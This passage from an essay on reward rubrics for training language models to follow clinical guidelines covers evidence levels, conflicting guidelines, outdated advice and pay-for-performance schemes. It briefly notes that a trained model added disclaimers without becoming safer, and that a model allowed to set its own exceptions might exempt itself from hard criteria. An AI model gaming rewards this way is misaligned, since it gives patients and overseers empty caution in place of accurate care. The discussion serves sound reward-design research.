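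*Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) counted the recommendations at each level of evidence in 51 guidelines. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024.

| Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A (%) | Level B (%) | Level C (%) |
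|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, current in 2019 | 2,930 | 8.5 | 50.0 | 41.5 |
| European, current in 2019 | 3,399 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 54.8 |
| Both, 2013–2024 | 10,923 | 14.1 | 40.0 | 46.0 |

The firmest recommendations, Class I and Class III, don't have much better support. In the combined American and European figures from Fanaroff and colleagues, only 17% of them had level A evidence, and 44% rested on expert opinion. The share at level A hadn't grown since the previous versions of the same guidelines.

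Expert opinion can be right even when no trial supports it, and some trials would be unethical to run, such as one in which doctors ignored half of the patients with chest pain. But a criterion such as "recommends drug A" gives the same reward whether twenty trials support the drug or a committee agreed on it without them, so the model learns to recommend the drug with equal confidence in either case.

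Giving more points to recommendations with better evidence would favour whatever is easy to test in a trial. In American guidelines on heart valves and congenital heart disease, only 2% of recommendations reached level A, the highest level of evidence. An essential emergency step might also earn fewer points than a well-studied drug. Evidence levels are probably more useful for deciding how confidently an answer should make a recommendation.

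### One patient with five diseases

Most guidelines cover a single disease, but many patients have several. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) worked out what would happen if doctors followed every relevant guideline for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman. She had diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic lung disease, all of moderate severity.

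She would take 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, at five different times, and they would cost her $406 a month. She would also have 14 other things to do, such as exercise and diet changes. Some of the advice could conflict. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline cautioned that some people with advanced nerve damage in their feet should avoid it.

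Boyd and colleagues had tried to make the plan as simple and cheap as the guidelines allowed. A rubric that pooled the criteria from all five guidelines would reward a plan like this one most highly. Each criterion could be sound, but none would deduct points for the overall burden.

Combining guidelines can also create dangers that none of them mentions. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues, 2015) examined 12 guidelines from NICE, the body that writes national guidelines for England, for potentially serious interactions between the drugs in three of them and the drugs in all 12. It found 133 for type 2 diabetes, 111 for heart failure and 89 for depression. The diabetes guideline mentioned two of its interactions, and the heart failure guideline mentioned none. "Potentially serious" refers to the severity of the harm, not its likelihood. Dumbreck and colleagues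 also point out that there are too many interactions for a paper guideline to list. A drug database can check any pair of drugs, so it could supply the missing criteria.

Software can find some conflicts between recommendations. In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) had a language model translate 12 Chinese guidelines on one family of diabetes drugs into logical rules. A program called a solver then looked for pairs of rules that could apply to the same patient but give incompatible advice.

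| Type of conflict | Pairs found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The rules cover exactly the same patients | 37 | Continue the drug in patients on dialysis; stop it in patients on dialysis |
| One rule covers a subgroup of the other's patients | 115 | Avoid a drug if kidney function is below 45; never use it below 30 |
| The rules cover different groups that overlap | 2,442 | Give the drug for diabetes with kidney disease; don't give it to patients with symptoms of low blood pressure |

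About 94% of the conflicts are in the last row. (The paper's text gives 90.6%, which doesn't match its counts.) Many of them are probably easy for a doctor to settle, because a reason not to give a drug normally overrides a reason to give it, but a weighted sum has no such rule. If "recommends the drug" and "does not recommend the drug" are worth 3 points each, every answer gets 3 out of 6 and the model learns nothing about which is right. If one is worth more, the weights determine which recommendation the model learns to make.

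On a test set of 226 pairs of rules, the system found 90% of the conflicts, while GPT-5 found 19%. The comparison favours the system because Xie and Du built the test set from its output and had experts correct it, so the set may omit conflicts that the system missed. The language model translated only 80% of the rules correctly, and an expert fixed the rest before the solver produced the counts in the table. Despite the paper's title, the system only detects conflicts, and people have to resolve them.

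Guidelines on the same disease can disagree too. The British and Brazilian guidelines that Bhatt and Zitnik compared reach the same recommendation in different ways, but other guidelines recommend different things. Xie and Du cite a review of guidelines on preventing heart disease in which only 44 of 124 groups of related recommendations were consistent. Using one country's guidelines, as MedGuideX does, makes the reward consistent, but a model trained on American guidelines would give American advice to a patient in Brazil.

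### Rules that change

The EU's AI Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed that date to December 2, 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. A model trained on the earlier text would give companies the wrong dates. If its rubric rewarded the original date, a grader who applied the rubric accurately would now mark the correct answer wrong.

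Clinical guidelines change more slowly. The American heart societies generally publish full revisions in five-year cycles, according to their guideline on artery disease in the legs (AHA/ACC, 2016). In *Updated recommendations*, the median gap between versions of nine NICE guidelines was 7.2 years. That may be too long. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* cites an older estimate, based on 17 American guidelines, that about half were out of date after 5.8 years. A model can therefore follow the current version and still give outdated advice.

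Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) traced 619 Class I recommendations from American heart guidelines into the next version. The new versions kept 80.0% of them, weakened or reversed 9.2%, and dropped 10.8%. Recommendations supported by several randomised trials had the highest retention rate, 90.5%, compared with 73.7% for those based on opinion. Developers could use the level of evidence to decide which criteria to recheck most often.

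Models sometimes give outdated advice. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the old one 15.1% and the other wrong answers 2.9%, so most of the wrong recommendations it chose had once been right. Newer models may do better, and people asking a chatbot for advice don't normally offer it the old answer as an option.

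Accuracy declined gradually as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the date a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in the training text because fewer documents have cited them yet. A grader working from memory might therefore reject an answer for being more up to date than the grader.

### Giving the model the current text

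One remedy is to let the model look up the current version of the standard. Guan and colleagues tested this with two sets of search tools. The table shows how often each model chose the current recommendation.

| Model | No tools (%) | ToolUniverse (%) | Biomni (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.1 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5 | 79.7 | 85.3 | 76.6 |

Only one of the four combinations helped much. In one failure, the model retrieved the right guideline along with other web pages and still answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues blame conflicts between the sources. Retrieval also did badly in the MedDEx experiments, where Qwen3-8B scored 51.7% on the MedGUIDE cancer questions with a guideline-retrieval method and 68.8% when Lu and colleagues simply asked it to apply the guideline. These were small models, but the result suggests that a search step can make answers worse even when the right guideline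 is available.

After finding the new text, a model still has to use it correctly. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes to recommendations. Each model received the old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline, and had to give the new recommendation. GPT-5 graded whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every important part of the change.

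| Model | Recognised the change (%) | Clinically correct (%) | Fully applied the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Incomplete answers more often left something out, such as a condition on who should get the treatment, than repeated old advice. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers kept outdated content. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers and judged that 144 hadn't fully applied the change. Of those 144, 61 were clinically incorrect.

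Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first reduced outdated content to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness to 82.6%, but the share of answers that fully applied the change barely moved (59.3%). Outdated content was most likely to remain when the revision changed the strength of a recommendation or the patients it covered. After an update, criteria should name the new dose, patient group or strength, because many incomplete answers would probably meet a criterion such as "reflects the new guideline".

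Developers can also keep versions of the rubric, recording each criterion's source, its version and the dates when it applied. When a standard is revised, they can then see which criteria need rewriting. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* already does some of this for its test criteria. Old versions remain useful because a lawyer may need to know what the law required in 2025. Models answer such questions poorly. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as on the current one.

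Revising a rubric doesn't change a model already trained on the old one. To avoid retraining after every revision, a developer could put the standard in the trained model's prompt and vary the version during training, so that the reward depends on applying whichever version the prompt contains. The developer could then swap in a new text when the standard changes. This would rule out the hidden-passage design of Bhattarai and colleagues, and the model would still have to apply the whole text, which is where the models in the study by Zeng and colleagues fell short.

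### Paying doctors by points

Boyd and colleagues warned that paying doctors to follow guidelines for single diseases could reward the wrong care for older patients. The year before, the UK had started a very large scheme of this kind, the Quality and Outcomes Framework. It gave general practitioners points for meeting targets, many taken from guidelines, such as keeping a diabetic patient's blood pressure below a certain level. The points were initially worth up to about a quarter of a practice's income.

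In 2009 the health researcher Stephen Campbell and colleagues reported on care in 42 English practices before and after the scheme began. At first, care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than before, but care for heart disease, which was already improving, did not. By 2007 progress had slowed for all three conditions. The parts of asthma and heart disease care that earned no points had got worse, and patients were less likely to see the same doctor each time.

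A larger study by Tim Doran and colleagues in 2011 used records from 148 practices. The quality of rewarded care initially rose above its earlier trend, while the quality of unrewarded care had fallen slightly below its trend by the third year. Some of the gains may have come from better record-keeping. When England stopped paying for some of the targets in 2014, recorded performance on them fell immediately. Measures that depended on laboratory tests fell too, which suggests that care itself changed.

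These side effects were fairly small, but doctors have professional duties and patients in front of them as well as a points list. A model in training may have only the reward and a penalty for changing too quickly. Mahmoud and colleagues found larger side effects in their medical model than any in these studies of doctors.

### Exceptions

The British scheme let doctors leave a patient out of a target for a good reason, for example because the patient refused treatment, was too frail or already took the highest dose they could tolerate. The patient then counted neither for nor against the practice. Most rubrics lack this useful option. In the scheme's first year, practices excluded a median of about 6% of patients, but around 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. Doran and colleagues couldn't tell whether those practices excluded patients for sound medical reasons or for the money.

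A rubric could treat exceptions in the same way:

reward = (weight of the applicable criteria met) ÷ (total weight of the applicable criteria)

Suppose a rubric is worth 10 points, 4 of them for starting a blood thinner, and the patient has decided against the drug after a full discussion. A response that respects this decision and meets every other criterion scores 6/10. If the developer removes the blood thinner criterion, the response scores 6/6, but so does one that starts the drug anyway and meets the other criteria. To favour the better response, the developer has to replace the criterion, perhaps with 4 points for acknowledging the decision and discussing alternatives. The first response then scores 10/10 and the second 6/10.

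The developer should settle these exceptions before training, based on the facts of the case. If the model being trained could make its own exceptions, it would probably learn to exempt itself from the hardest criteria.

Nobody can list every exception to a standard in advance. The AHA and ACC say their guidelines are suitable "in most, but not all, circumstances" and do not replace clinical judgement. PEP 8 also allows for exceptions. Legal rules leave some cases unsettled because their general terms have no exact boundaries, a feature known as open texture.

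A criterion could instead give credit for a reasoned departure from the guideline. The response would have to state the usual recommendation, identify a fact about the patient that makes it unsuitable, and propose an alternative. A grader could check the recommendation against the guideline and the fact against the patient's chart. Deciding whether the fact justifies the departure takes judgement, and a lenient grader would teach the model to make excuses for departing from the guideline in every case. Cases where experts agree that the usual recommendation is right would help detect this.

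### Saying that nobody knows

Sometimes the standard doesn't cover a question. Of the nine guidelines Boyd and colleagues reviewed, only the one on diabetes discussed whether a patient would live long enough to benefit from treatment. The *Position* paper also found clinical criteria that the relevant guideline didn't address. In such cases, a good answer would say that the guideline doesn't cover the question.

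Rewarding uncertainty can reduce correct answers as well as outdated ones, as the results from Guan and colleagues illustrate. GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 36.7% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 never did. GPT-4o gave the superseded recommendation less than half as often as GPT-4.1 (7.6% against 16.9%), but it was also right much less often (45.0% against 71.1%).

HealthBench includes criteria on whether a reply expresses the right amount of uncertainty, and several teams have trained models on its rubrics. Those criteria were mixed in with many others, so the overall scores don't show their effect. A general bonus for caution would be easy to exploit, because a model can add disclaimers without becoming safer. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained did this.

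The criterion therefore has to depend on the strength of the evidence behind each recommendation. If the evidence is level A, the model could earn points for stating the recommendation plainly and lose points for hedging. If it is level C, the model could earn points for giving the recommendation and adding that it rests on expert opinion.
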